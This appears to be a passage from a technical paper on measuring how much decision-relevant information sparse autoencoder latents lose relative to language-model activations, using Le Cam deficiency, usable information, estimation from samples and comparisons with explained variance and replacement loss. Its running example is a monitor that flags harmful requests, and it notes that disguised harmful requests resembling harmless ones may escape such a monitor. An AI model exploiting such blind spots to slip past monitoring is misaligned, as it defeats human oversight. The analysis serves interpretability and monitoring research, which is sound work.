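For example, suppose four activation vectors have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an encoder gives the first two one code and the last two another. The best decoder outputs the more probable vector for each code. It is correct with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the score is 0.4.

The displayed formula in the 2014 paper has x′ = x where it should have x′ ≠ x. It also has a factor of 2, which comes from the wider range of losses. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) restates the theorem with the correct symbol.

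In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use information theory to arrive at the same hardest task, reconstructing the input. They count two representations as similar for a task if neither adds any information about the answer once the other is known. Representations that are similar for one task are then similar for every coarser task, meaning one whose answer can be worked out from the first task's answer. Every task whose answer depends only on the input is coarser than reconstruction in this sense, so similarity for reconstruction guarantees similarity for all of them.

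### Why the unrestricted score is 0 or 1

The theorem has an awkward consequence for sparse autoencoders. The derivation that follows is our own and not a published result.

Suppose that h has d entries and a probability density, so any set with zero volume has zero probability, and that at most k latents are active at once, with k smaller than d. For a fixed set of active latents, the encoder computes their values as a linear function of h plus a constant. These values give at most k linear equations in d unknowns, which leave at least d − k independent directions in which h can move without changing the code. A decoder gives one answer per code, so it recovers h exactly at no more than one point on any line along these directions. The points it recovers therefore have zero total probability for each set of active latents, and because there are finitely many such sets, they have zero probability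 overall. The same is true of a decoder that answers at random, because its probability of recovering h is an average over decoders that don't.

The lowest possible probability of a wrong reconstruction and the score are therefore both 1. With 4,096 entries and 32 active latents, 4,064 directions remain free, but an autoencoder with only 1 active latent, or with 4,095, would also score 1.

The decisions behind this score are absurd. One could be to name three digits, far past the decimal point, of a weighted sum of activations that the latents don't determine. A reader with h can compute the digits, but a reader with only the latents has to guess among 1,000 possibilities and is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

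In practice, however, researchers use a finite set of prompts. If the encoder gives every prompt in the set a different code, the decoder can be a table that lists the activation vector for each code. This decoder makes no errors, so the score is 0.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts produce different activation vectors at the last token with probability 1, given smooth components, random initial weights and training by gradient descent. They found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every token in the prompt.

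The proof does not extend to latents. Two prompts that activate no latents get the same code, and collisions are common if one keeps only a few on/off indicators, as Li and Shen did. But the exact values of 32 active latents could easily be different for every prompt in a finite set.

A hash of the prompt would score as well as such an autoencoder. A hash function turns a text into a short string with no visible relation to its content, and a good one almost never gives two texts the same string. An unlimited reader with a table listing the activations for each hash loses nothing by seeing only the hash, but nobody would call the hash an interpretation.

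So the same autoencoder scores 1 if we treat activations as continuous and 0 if we treat them as a finite set, and the score doesn't depend on what the latents represent in either case. If the encoder merges some of the prompts, the score lies in between, but it only measures how often the merging makes exact recovery fail. The unrestricted score can't rank autoencoders by anything their users care about, so we have to restrict the states, the losses, or the readers and simulators to get a useful one.

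### Restricting the states

The operator who flags harmful requests needs only two states, harmful and harmless. With so few states, the simulator only has to produce vectors with the right distribution for each. It doesn't have to recover h, and it may fill in irrelevant detail at random.

The score now depends on what is on the list. In Akdemir's example, the state has two yes/no parts, u and v. The full observation reveals both, but the representation reveals only u. For instance, u could be whether a request concerns weapons, and v whether the person asking intends harm. Someone who needs only u loses nothing. But a simulator has to guess v and cannot guarantee an error below 1/2, so the deficiency is 1/2. If the list contained only u, the deficiency would be 0. Perfect performance on one task therefore puts no useful limit on the deficiency for a longer list.

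The deficiency also depends on how the list groups cases. A "harmful" state is a distribution over many kinds of harmful request, and whoever collects the data chooses that distribution. Suppose the activations distinguish harmless requests, plainly harmful ones and disguised harmful ones, but the latents give the disguised requests the same code as the harmless ones. If the list contains all three kinds, no simulator can tell the disguised requests from the harmless ones, and the deficiency is 1/2. If the list contains only "harmful" and "harmless", and 10% of harmful requests are disguised, the ROC shortcut gives a deficiency of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. With a test set in which only 1% of harmful requests are disguised, the same autoencoder gets a deficiency of about 0.01.

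A more detailed list of states is safer, because a simulator whose error is at most ε for each kind of request also has an error of at most ε for any mixture of them. But as the list grows towards one state per prompt, we return to the problem of exact reconstruction. With a short list, the score still covers every loss on the listed states, but it misses any danger that nobody thought to list.

### Restricting the losses

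If we know the decision, we can fix the loss and measure only the rise in its risk. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, calls this the ℓ-deficiency, where ℓ stands for the loss. (This is a different Nikolaou from the one who proved that prompts have distinct activations.) In our notation,

Δ_ℓ(z) = lowest average risk from z − lowest average risk from h

Its value is zero exactly when the reader can work out from z which action is best given h, provided only one action is best. Li and Shen's penalty for two on/off indicators is the same type of quantity, with full knowledge of the situation in place of h.

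Log loss is a common choice in machine learning. The reader assigns a probability to every label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. The ℓ-deficiency then equals the conditional mutual information I(h; θ | z), the number of bits that h adds about the state for someone who already knows z. Log loss is unbounded, so this value is not on the deficiency's 0-to-1 scale.

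Nikolaou gives an example in which two losses require different information. The input is 19 bits long and consists of a number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The label is 1 if the number is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, but noise flips it with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd. A reader who has to name the label, and loses 1 for an error, needs only one bit, which is whether the number is at least 4. Under log loss, the reader also needs to know whether the number is even or odd, because that determines how confident to be.

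If a representation keeps only that first bit, its deficiency is 0 for naming the label and about 0.014 bits for log loss. Le Cam's deficiency, with the label as the state, is 0.025. The problem that attains it is again naming the label, but with label 1 making up only 15% of cases. The lowest possible error rate is then 12.5% with the full input and 15% with the single bit. A deficiency of zero for one loss and one prior therefore does not guarantee a deficiency of zero if either changes.

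On the other hand, covering every loss can lead to a worse choice when only one matters. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) compared two ways of compressing data from three classes into a feature with two values. The first method minimised the weighted deficiency, which takes every loss into account. The second was designed for one loss, which penalises mistakes about the second class more heavily. On the scale used here, the weighted deficiencies were similar, at 0.31 for the first method and 0.35 for the second. But under the loss that mattered, the first method raised the risk by 1.075 and the second by only 0.325 (this loss can exceed 1).

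Decisions that tolerate small errors form a useful class between these extremes. Suppose that acting on x′ when the right vector is x raises the expected loss by at most λ times the distance between them. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that the features raise the average risk by at most λε in every such problem if and only if some decoder's output is, on average, within ε of the original vector. For example, a decoder with an average distance of 0.2 limits the rise to 0.1 for all decisions with λ = 0.5.

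This version avoids the absurd score of 1 for continuous activations because a reconstruction now only has to be close. But someone has to choose λ. If two requests with nearly identical activations call for opposite actions, λ is very large and the bound is of little use. These may be the cases an operator worries about, such as a dangerous request written to resemble a harmless one. In 2014, van Rooyen and Williamson wrote that a theory like Le Cam's for restricted sets of losses in general was still "open and uncharted".

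### Restricting the reader

So far the reader has been able to use any rule at all. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They specify a set V of rules that the reader can apply, each of which turns an observation into a probability for every label. The usable information is

I_V(z → θ) = H_V(θ) − H_V(θ | z)

Here H_V(θ | z) is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves with z as input, and H_V(θ) is the lowest without z. If V contains every possible rule, the difference is ordinary mutual information. For linear rules that predict a numerical quantity with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the difference is the variance that the rule explains. Explained variance therefore measures usable information for one particular reader.

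Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages. An encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a real reader can learn almost nothing about those plans from the encrypted text until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, but it can never increase mutual information.

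Latents can serve a limited reader better than activations for the same reason. Suppose a network has two independent activations, h₁ and h₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a request is harmful when they differ. Logistic regression on h₁ and h₂ can do no better than give every request a 50% probability of being harmful, so the usable information for this reader is 0 bits. An encoder computes two latents, z₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂) and z₂ = max(0, h₂ − h₁). For a harmful request one of them is 2, and for a harmless request both are 0. Logistic regression on the latents can come as close to certainty as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. The latents still lose information, because they are the same for a harmless request whether its activations are both +1 or both −1.

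A score computed for a restricted set of readers may not apply to any others. Xu and colleagues tested features that other researchers' methods had trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three standard datasets, that family could not recover the attribute from the features, but other families could. Almudévar and Ortega point out more generally that two representations may look different to a rigid reader but identical to a more flexible one. A score for logistic regression is therefore weak evidence of what a person, or a larger network, could do with the same latents.

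The reader can also be a part of the network. To test this, researchers train a small map, called a stitcher, to convert one representation (A) into the format of another (B), then feed the result into the layers that normally receive B. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the rise in loss with the best available stitcher, counted as zero if the loss falls, is a form of usable information, namely what B adds for these layers once they have A. Stitching from B to A may not work even if stitching from A to B does, so a test of whether two representations are equally good needs both directions.

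### Restricting the simulator

Another way to bring in limits is to keep the definition of the deficiency but allow fewer simulators. Akdemir considers programs that run within a fixed time budget. With fewer simulators, the smallest worst-case error cannot fall, so the restricted score is still an upper bound on the rise in risk. The reader has to run both the simulator and their original decision rule, so a fast simulator doesn't help a reader whose rule is slow.

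However, there may be no decision problem that attains the restricted score. The half of the randomization criterion that guarantees one assumes that every decision rule is available as a simulator. Suppose an instrument gives the same reports as H with the words "harmful" and "harmless" swapped, and the only permitted simulator passes reports on unchanged. The simulator's error is 0.8 in both states, but a reader who knows about the swap can reverse it and lose nothing in any decision. A high restricted score may therefore come from a poor set of simulators rather than a loss of information.

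Limiting the simulator also changes the comparison in the other direction. If the encoder is too complex to be in the permitted set of simulators, δ(activations, latents) can exceed zero, which would reflect a benefit of having the latents already computed.

A time limit alone does not rule out the hash. For a fixed set of prompts, a program can store the whole table of codes and activations and look up each entry quickly. Akdemir raises the same problem for programs chosen separately for each problem size, since each can have its answers built in. One would also have to limit the simulator's size or test it on prompts not used to build it.

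### A score built on Blackwell's order

Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, takes a more abstract approach and starts from properties that a score for interpretable representations should have. The score is a ratio between 0 and 1:

E = S / S_ref

S measures how useful the representation is for a task, and S_ref is the value that counts as full usefulness. Katende requires the ratio of S to S_ref to satisfy five axioms. It must be bounded, must not rise when the representation is processed further, must not change under a change of coordinates, and must converge as the sample grows. It must also agree with Blackwell's order, which means that if one representation can simulate another exactly, it must score at least as high.

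The axioms let the user choose S and S_ref. S can be based on risk, a measure of faithfulness or an estimate of mutual information. If S and S_ref both track mutual information, E lies between fixed multiples of I(z; θ)/I(h; θ), apart from an error term. Katende notes that estimates of this ratio can exceed 1 when the two estimators have different biases.

Agreement with Blackwell's order is a weak requirement because it does not constrain the scores of the many pairs that the order leaves unranked. For an unlimited reader, the lowest risk under any single loss agrees with the order, so the requirement does not help choose the states or the loss.

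The requirement that a score respect Blackwell's order may be too strong for a measure of interpretability, because such a score can't be higher for an encoding just because a limited reader finds it easier to use. The original latents and a reversible scrambling of them can each simulate the other, so they must have the same score, however unreadable the scrambled version is. Usable information violates this requirement, since it is higher for a decrypted message than for the encrypted one.

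## Estimating the deficiency from samples

All the examples so far used known probabilities. A researcher studying a language model has only a sample of requests of each kind, along with the activations the network computes for them and the latents the encoder computes. The researcher must estimate δ(latents, activations) from these samples.

### Why direct estimation fails

Computing the deficiency means searching over simulators and evaluating a total variation distance for each, and for activation vectors even one such distance is too hard to estimate. Suppose we draw 1,000 vectors from each of two distributions and treat the samples as the distributions themselves. No vector occurs in both samples, so the event "the vector belongs to the first sample" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The estimated distance is therefore 1, even if the two distributions are identical.

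Sorting the vectors into cells helps only if there are few cells. If we split each of 20 independent entries at its median, we get about a million equally likely cells. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution would then have about one cell in common, so the estimated distance would be about 0.999, although the true distance is 0. Splitting a vector with 4,096 entries in the same way would give 2^4096 cells.

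Two teams wanted to compare models' internal vectors by their deficiency but found it too hard to estimate, so they used *information sufficiency* instead. Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, call the deficiency intractable because of the total variation distance. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, call its estimation "notably challenging". To estimate information sufficiency, both teams fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions that predicts one model's vectors from another's, and measure how much the prediction reduces uncertainty. Across 56 language tasks, Darrin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between models' rankings by information sufficiency and by performance.

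Information sufficiency has no upper limit and does not bound the rise in risk. Fosse and colleagues computed it for fine-tuned versions of the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and acknowledge that it ignores the labels, which are the states in our terms. In one of their tests, it gave the opposite of the expected result. One small transformer learned to tell whether a given character came first in a sequence, and another learned to answer both that question and a similar one about the last character. The second model's vectors should predict the first's better than the reverse, but the score was 0.188 for predicting the first from the second and 0.236 for predicting the second from the first. Fosse and colleagues attribute this to the greater entropy of the second model's vectors.

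### Reducing each source to a score

If there are only a few states, we can avoid the high-dimensional problem altogether. Choose any prior π that gives every state a positive probability, and let p(h) be the list of posterior probabilities, that is, the probability of each state given the activation vector h. By Bayes' rule, the density of h in state θ is

A_θ(h) = p_θ(h) m(h) / π_θ

where m(h) is the density of h over all states together. Among vectors with the same posterior p, only m(h) varies, and it does not depend on the state. A simulator that knows only p can therefore draw a vector at random from all those with that posterior, and the result has the right distribution in every state. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. As *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) puts the general rule, a summary is sufficient exactly when a simulator can recover the distribution of the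 full data from it.

The activations and their posterior are thus garblings of each other. *Complementary Information Sources* notes that replacing a source with an equivalent one leaves the deficiency unchanged. We can therefore replace both the activations and the latents with their posteriors. With two states, each posterior is a single number between 0 and 1, however many entries the original vector had.

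The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled requests for each state, record their activations and latents, and set some of the requests aside as a test set.
2. Train one classifier to predict the probability of each state from the activations, and another to predict it from the latents.
3. Sort the test scores of each classifier into bins, say 20, and record what proportion of each state's requests falls in each bin.
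4. Treat the two resulting tables as finite experiments. With two states, compare their ROC curves. With more, solve the linear program, which has only 400 simulator probabilities if each table has 20 bins.

The training data can contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests even if harmful ones are rare in practice, because the posterior is sufficient under any prior that gives both kinds of request nonzero probability.

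The classifiers should be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of requests with a score of 0.8 are harmful. But calibration does not make a score sufficient, since a classifier that gives every request the average rate of harm is perfectly calibrated and useless. Scores that are too high or too low don't hurt the estimate if they still rank the requests correctly, because step 3 counts the actual outcomes in each bin. Giving the same score to requests whose true posteriors differ makes the estimate worse.

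### What imperfect classifiers do to the estimate

A classifier's score is a garbling of its input, so it supports decisions at most as good as the input does. Replacing the latents with an imperfect score can only raise the deficiency, because the simulator gets less information, while replacing the activations with one can only lower it, because the simulator has less to reproduce. We have to do both, so the deficiency between two trained classifiers is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one. Binning the latents or the activations has the same effect as replacing them with a score.

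For example, suppose the activations support 90% accuracy in both states and the latents 70%, as with H and Z earlier, so the true deficiency is 0.2. If training finds a rule with only 80% accuracy for the activations, the estimate is 0.1. If it finds the best rule for the activations but a rule with only 60% accuracy for the latents, the estimate is 0.3.

We can get an upper bound on δ(latents, activations) without the classifier on activations. (This argument and the next are our own.) Suppose a classifier that reads the latents is wrong on at most 4% of requests in each state. Its output then imitates, with an error of at most 0.04, an instrument that always names the right state. Activations cannot be better than that instrument, so δ(latents, activations) is at most 0.04, apart from sampling error. The bound is loose if the activations are far from perfect. For H and Z, it is 0.3, while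 the true value is 0.2.

A lower bound on the deficiency requires knowing the lowest risk achievable from the latents. This is possible if the reader sees only a few on/off indicators. Li and Shen's two indicators have four patterns, so one can count the outcomes for each pattern and work out the best action. If a classifier on the activations has a lower risk than this best rule, the difference is a lower bound. With thousands of latents, a better classifier on the latents might always exist.

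Another option is to accept the limits of the classifiers and instead estimate a deficiency for restricted readers. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) defines one and proves that it has the same connection to risk as Le Cam's deficiency, provided the restriction allows any further processing of what the reader computes.

### How many examples it takes

Even perfect classifiers leave sampling error. For one state and one source, let F(t) be the proportion of scores at or below t. The detection and false-alarm rates at every threshold follow from such functions, so we need a margin of error that holds for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. With n independent examples, the whole estimated curve is within

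√(ln 40 / (2n))

of the true one with 95% confidence. This is about 0.043 for 1,000 examples. A margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

The comparison of latents with activations uses four of these curves, one for each combination of source and state. With 1,000 examples per state, the margin that covers all four curves with 95% confidence is 0.050. An error of that size in each source's ROC curve can shift the estimated deficiency by twice as much, or about 0.10, which is half the deficiency between H and Z. To keep the error in the estimated deficiency to at most 0.02 with the same confidence, we would need about 25,400 examples per state.

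The error also depends on the number of cells, which grows with the number of states. For a table with b cells, the expected total variation error for one state is at most ½√((b − 1)/n). With n = 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.07 for 20 cells. Three states have two free posterior probabilities, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives 210 possible cells, which raises the bound to 0.23. Coarser bins need fewer examples but discard more information.

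Sampling error can also bias the estimate. If the latents lose nothing, random variation can only push the estimate up, because a deficiency cannot be negative. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, studied the bias of a related quantity, the information about a stimulus that one brain region carries and another lacks. They believe they were the first to raise the issue of bias in such quantities, and they propose a correction for Gaussian data.

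All of these margins assume a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly as data arrive needs a confidence sequence, a margin that holds at every sample size.

### Why a rare state is expensive

The deficiency is a maximum over states, so the precision of its estimate depends on the number of examples in each state rather than the total. If 1% of requests are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones requires labeling about 100,000 requests, and finding 18,400 requires labeling about 1.84 million. The extra harmless examples do not reduce the estimation error for the harmful state.

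The weighted deficiency takes far fewer samples to estimate, but only because it hardly depends on harmful requests. If harmful requests have a weight of 1%, an error of 0.04 in the distance for that state changes the weighted deficiency by at most 0.0004.

There are easier ways to collect harmful requests, such as having testers write them or searching old conversations for keywords, but they change the mix of cases. A keyword search finds mostly obvious requests, so the estimated deficiency could be too low.

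The problem is worse for the auditor, because each of the auditor's examples is a separately trained model. With 20 models per state, the margin for a single curve is 0.30.

### The variational deficiency bottleneck

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, avoid a separate estimate by building a kind of deficiency into the training of a classifier. An encoder turns an input x into a random code z, and a decoder turns z into a probability for each label. They define the deficiency of a decoder as the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all encoders, between the true label probabilities given x and those that the encoder and decoder produce together. Each training step goes as follows:

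1. The encoder computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution from x, and the program draws M codes from that distribution.
2. The decoder computes the probability of the correct label from each code, and the program averages the M probabilities.
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of this average, plus β times a penalty that limits how much the code reveals about the input.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss.

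With M = 1, this method is the same as the older variational information bottleneck. With more codes, it takes the logarithm of the average, whereas the older method averages the logarithms.

The differences in accuracy were small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, test accuracy was 98.78% with twelve codes and 98.69% with one, both at β = 10⁻⁵. But with twelve codes, the representation kept about 50 fewer bits of information about the image and just as much about the label. On versions of MNIST with noise, blur and other corruptions, the new variants made 6% to 15% fewer errors than the older method. On corrupted photographs from the CIFAR-10 set, they made between 3% fewer errors and slightly more.

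This makes it a workable training method, but its deficiency differs from Le Cam's, as Banerjee and colleagues explain. In Le Cam's definition, the simulator works from what the reader observes. In the bottleneck's definition, the random step comes before the decoder, and an encoder that sees the full input chooses the code. The bottleneck's deficiency therefore measures whether the decoder has suitable predictions available, not whether a given set of latents carries enough information to pick the right one.

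They give an example in which the bottleneck's deficiency is zero but Le Cam's is not. The state is the result of a fair coin toss. The first source reveals it with probability 5/6 and is otherwise blank. The second source passes on the first one's report but blanks it out a fifth of the time, so it reveals the state with probability 2/3. With either source, a reader is certain of the result after a report and at 50% after a blank. The two sources therefore support the same set of predictions, which makes the bottleneck's deficiency zero. But someone who has to name the result is wrong 1/12 of the time with the first source and 1/6 of the time with the second. Le Cam's deficiency is 1/12 by the ROC shortcut.

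To score an existing autoencoder, we would keep its encoder fixed and compare the lowest log loss achievable from the latents with the lowest achievable from the activations. Results in Banerjee et al. use this difference to bound the rise in average risk from using the latents instead of the activations. For example, a difference of 0.02 bits limits the rise to 0.083 for losses between 0 and 1. A measured difference of 0.02 bits does not guarantee this limit, because the trained classifiers may again not reach the lowest log loss from the latents or the activations.

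### Fitting a simulator to data

Akdemir's *Le Cam Distortion* takes a more direct approach and learns the simulator. In its experiments, a model trained on clean source data has to work on degraded target data. The method starts with a family of simulators, such as blurring an image and then adding noise, in which the amounts of blur and noise can vary. It applies a simulator to the source data, compares the result with real target data, and adjusts the amounts to reduce the difference. It then trains a predictor on the simulated data.

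The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which avoids estimating densities. It relies on a similarity function k that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are simulated vectors and y and y′ are real ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

This is zero if the two distributions are the same. A setting called the bandwidth determines how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar.

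On CIFAR-10 photographs, the method raised accuracy on degraded images from 17.5% to 26.5% and left accuracy on clean images at about 81%. CycleGAN, which translates images in both directions, reached 34.7% on degraded images, but its accuracy on clean ones dropped to 46.3%. The fitted simulator had a blur of 0.43 and noise of 0.12, close to the true values of 0.50 and 0.10. The simulator had the same form as the degradation Akdemir applied, which made the task much easier than imitating activations would be. In a test with 20-dimensional Gaussian data, the fitted noise was 1.67, while the true value was about 5. In a simulated robot task with limited training, the method scored about 37, while a policy trained only on clean data scored about 959.

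The theory in Akdemir's paper needs correcting before anyone applies it to latents. Akdemir defines δ(A, B) as we do, as the error in simulating B from A, but Theorem 4.2 swaps the arguments. It states that if T is a summary of data X, δ(T, X) is always zero because anyone with X can compute T, but that reason shows that δ(X, T) is zero. The theorem also gives δ(X, T) = 0 as the condition for T to be sufficient, which would make every summary sufficient and imply that every autoencoder loses nothing. The correct condition is δ(T, X) = 0, which the proof in the paper's appendix establishes. Another passage recommends minimising δ(target, source), but the method simulates the target from the source, so the quantity to minimise is δ(source, target).

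The appendix also derives a lower bound of 8.49 for one deficiency, although no deficiency can exceed 1. The bound concerns a 20-dimensional Gaussian example in which one coordinate of the target is noisy and every mean lies between −1 and 1. The true deficiency is at most 0.38, because replacing the noisy coordinate with a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian and leaving the others unchanged keeps the error within 0.38 in every state.

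To estimate δ(latents, activations) with this method, we would have to fit a simulator that turns latents into activations, then compare the simulated and real activations separately for each state. *Le Cam Distortion* matches the overall distribution of unlabelled target data, which is not enough. For instance, when half of requests are harmful, H outputs "harmful" half the time. A simulator that ignores its input and flips a coin matches this rate exactly, but its error is 0.4 in each state.

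The simulator and the distance estimate introduce errors in opposite directions. A weak simulator overstates the deficiency, as any restriction on the simulators can. For the Kullback–Leibler version, Venkatesh and Schamberg (2021), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians*, allow only linear maps with added Gaussian noise and prove that the result is never below the true value. This restriction makes the search feasible for vectors with up to hundreds of entries. For Gaussian data, the result is also zero exactly when the true value is zero, but latents are far from Gaussian because nearly all of them are zero on any one input.

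A weak distance estimate understates the deficiency because it misses some of the differences between the simulated and real vectors. Half the true MMD is a lower bound on the total variation distance if the kernel k is at most 1, but a small MMD does not imply a small total variation distance. Akdemir demonstrates this with two distributions with the same mean and variance, where one has one peak and the other has two. Their total variation distance was about 0.40, but their MMD with a large bandwidth was about zero.

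These two problems make up the gap between theory and implementation that Akdemir acknowledges, and because of them the final number could be too high or too low. One useful check is to train a classifier to tell simulated activations from real ones within each state. If its accuracy is a on new examples, half real and half simulated, the simulator's total variation error in that state is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies an error of at least 0.2, but an accuracy of 50% could mean either that the simulator is excellent or that the classifier is poor.

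## Sparse autoencoders under reconstruction error, replacement loss and deficiency

Most current scores for sparse autoencoders compare the reconstruction ĥ with the original activations h, either directly or by running the rest of the network on each. These scores constrain the deficiency much less than one might expect.

### The measures in use

*Explained variance* is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

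explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is an average over tokens and ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation vector scores 0.

The other measures require replacing h with ĥ at one layer and running the rest of the network, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did. The *cross-entropy* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. The *replacement loss* is the rise in cross-entropy when ĥ replaces h.

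Many papers convert this rise into a percentage called *loss recovered*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, define it in a form equivalent to

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

where L_orig is the original cross-entropy, L_rec is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the cross-entropy after setting all the activations at that layer to zero.

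The *output divergence* measures how much the replacement changes the full next-token distribution. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), averaged over tokens, where P is the original distribution and Q is the distribution after the replacement. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Output divergence can reveal changes that do not affect the replacement loss. Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the replacement changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy does not change, but the total variation distance is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.64 nats.

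### Why zeroing is a flattering baseline

Suppose the cross-entropy is 3.0 originally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.2)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 97.8%. The score is this high mainly because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much, since the later layers then receive no information about the input. The zero baseline is worse than giving 50,000 tokens equal probabilities, which would produce a cross-entropy of 10.8.

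A much worse reconstruction, with a cross-entropy of 3.9, would still score 90% on loss recovered, although the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token would have fallen from 5.0% to 2.0%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They consider this comparison more natural than the percentage of loss recovered.

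Another, less destructive baseline replaces the activations with their average instead of zeros, as in *SharedSAE* (2026). A score of 0 then means that the reconstruction does no better than the average vector. If that replacement gave a cross-entropy of 7.0 in our example, the score would drop from 97.8% to 95.0%, while the replacement loss would stay at 0.2.

### Keeping 99% of the variance and losing the answer

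Explained variance depends on how large each part of the activations is, so it can be a very poor measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the information about the state that a decision depends on. We show this with a small example of our own.

Suppose the activation vector is h = (10u, v). The first entry depends on a fair coin u, equal to +1 or −1, which has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful. The second entry v is +1 with probability 0.9 for harmful requests and 0.1 for harmless ones, and −1 otherwise. This makes v the same as the report from instrument H. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. An approximation that keeps only one entry gets these scores:

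| Entry kept | Explained variance | Deficiency with respect to h |
|---|---|---|
| u | 100/101, or 99.0% | 0.4 |
| v | 1/101, or 1.0% | 0 |

A reader who has only v can toss a coin to supply u, and the result has exactly the right distribution in both states. With only u, the reader must make up v without any information about the state. If they output +1 with probability q, their error is 0.9 − q for harmful requests and q − 0.1 for harmless ones. The larger error is smallest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.4. Someone who has to decide whether a request is harmful is wrong 10% of the time with h and 50% of the time with u alone.

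Training minimises squared error, so an autoencoder that could keep only one entry would keep u. Explained variance is even more misleading when harmful requests are rare. If only 1% of requests are harmful, v varies less, so the explained variance from keeping u rises to 99.6%, but the deficiency remains 0.4.

Some language models have activations with a similarly dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the direction in which activations vary most from all the others, which it calls content. Autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, so the overall score understated the content error by a factor of about 890. An autoencoder that explains 99.96% of the variance could therefore still lose content that matters for a decision, although these figures don't measure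 whether that happened here.

The direction of an error also matters to the network. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the small model GPT-2 with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and the next-token probabilities changed much more than after random changes of the same size. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison, because Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary more in some directions than in others. When they drew random changes that followed the pattern of real activations, the effects were generally closer to those of the reconstruction errors, though this varied considerably between layers. The reconstruction errors may therefore not be unusually harmful. Still, in both experiments,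 errors of the same size could have very different effects, and explained variance does not capture this difference.

Squared error and sparsity together don't determine which autoencoder is better. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents, while each preserves some linear readout better than the other. The proof uses two inputs and changes the size of a different coordinate in each reconstruction. Each input still has its own active latent, so an unrestricted reader could tell the inputs apart with either code. The difference between the reconstructions would therefore appear in a score for restricted readers but not in the ordinary deficiency.

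### What replacement loss measures

Replacement loss is closer to a decision measure than explained variance is, because it is the rise in risk for one decision problem, predicting the next token under log loss. The rest of the network makes this prediction from the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the risk is an average over one body of text.

The deficiency covers every loss between 0 and 1 and assumes the best possible reader, whereas replacement loss uses one fixed loss and one fixed reader. Replacement loss therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the deficiency, as two cases show.

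First, the replacement loss can be large when the deficiency is zero. If an autoencoder's latents lose nothing relevant, multiplying its decoder's weights and constant by −1 leaves the latents unchanged, so a reader who uses them still loses nothing. But the remaining layers now receive every vector with its sign reversed, and their predictions are likely to be terrible.

Second, the replacement loss can be zero even when the deficiency is large. In the two-entry example, suppose the remaining layers use only u to predict the next token. Keeping u and discarding v leaves every prediction unchanged, so the replacement loss is zero, but an operator who wants to know whether the request is harmful has lost all the information about that. The replacement loss can even be negative, because the network doesn't always use its activations optimally and an error may improve its predictions.

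Banerjee and colleagues derived a bound from differences in log loss, but it does not apply here because it requires the *lowest* achievable log losses, and nobody trained the remaining layers on reconstructions.

### From output divergence to a bound on risk

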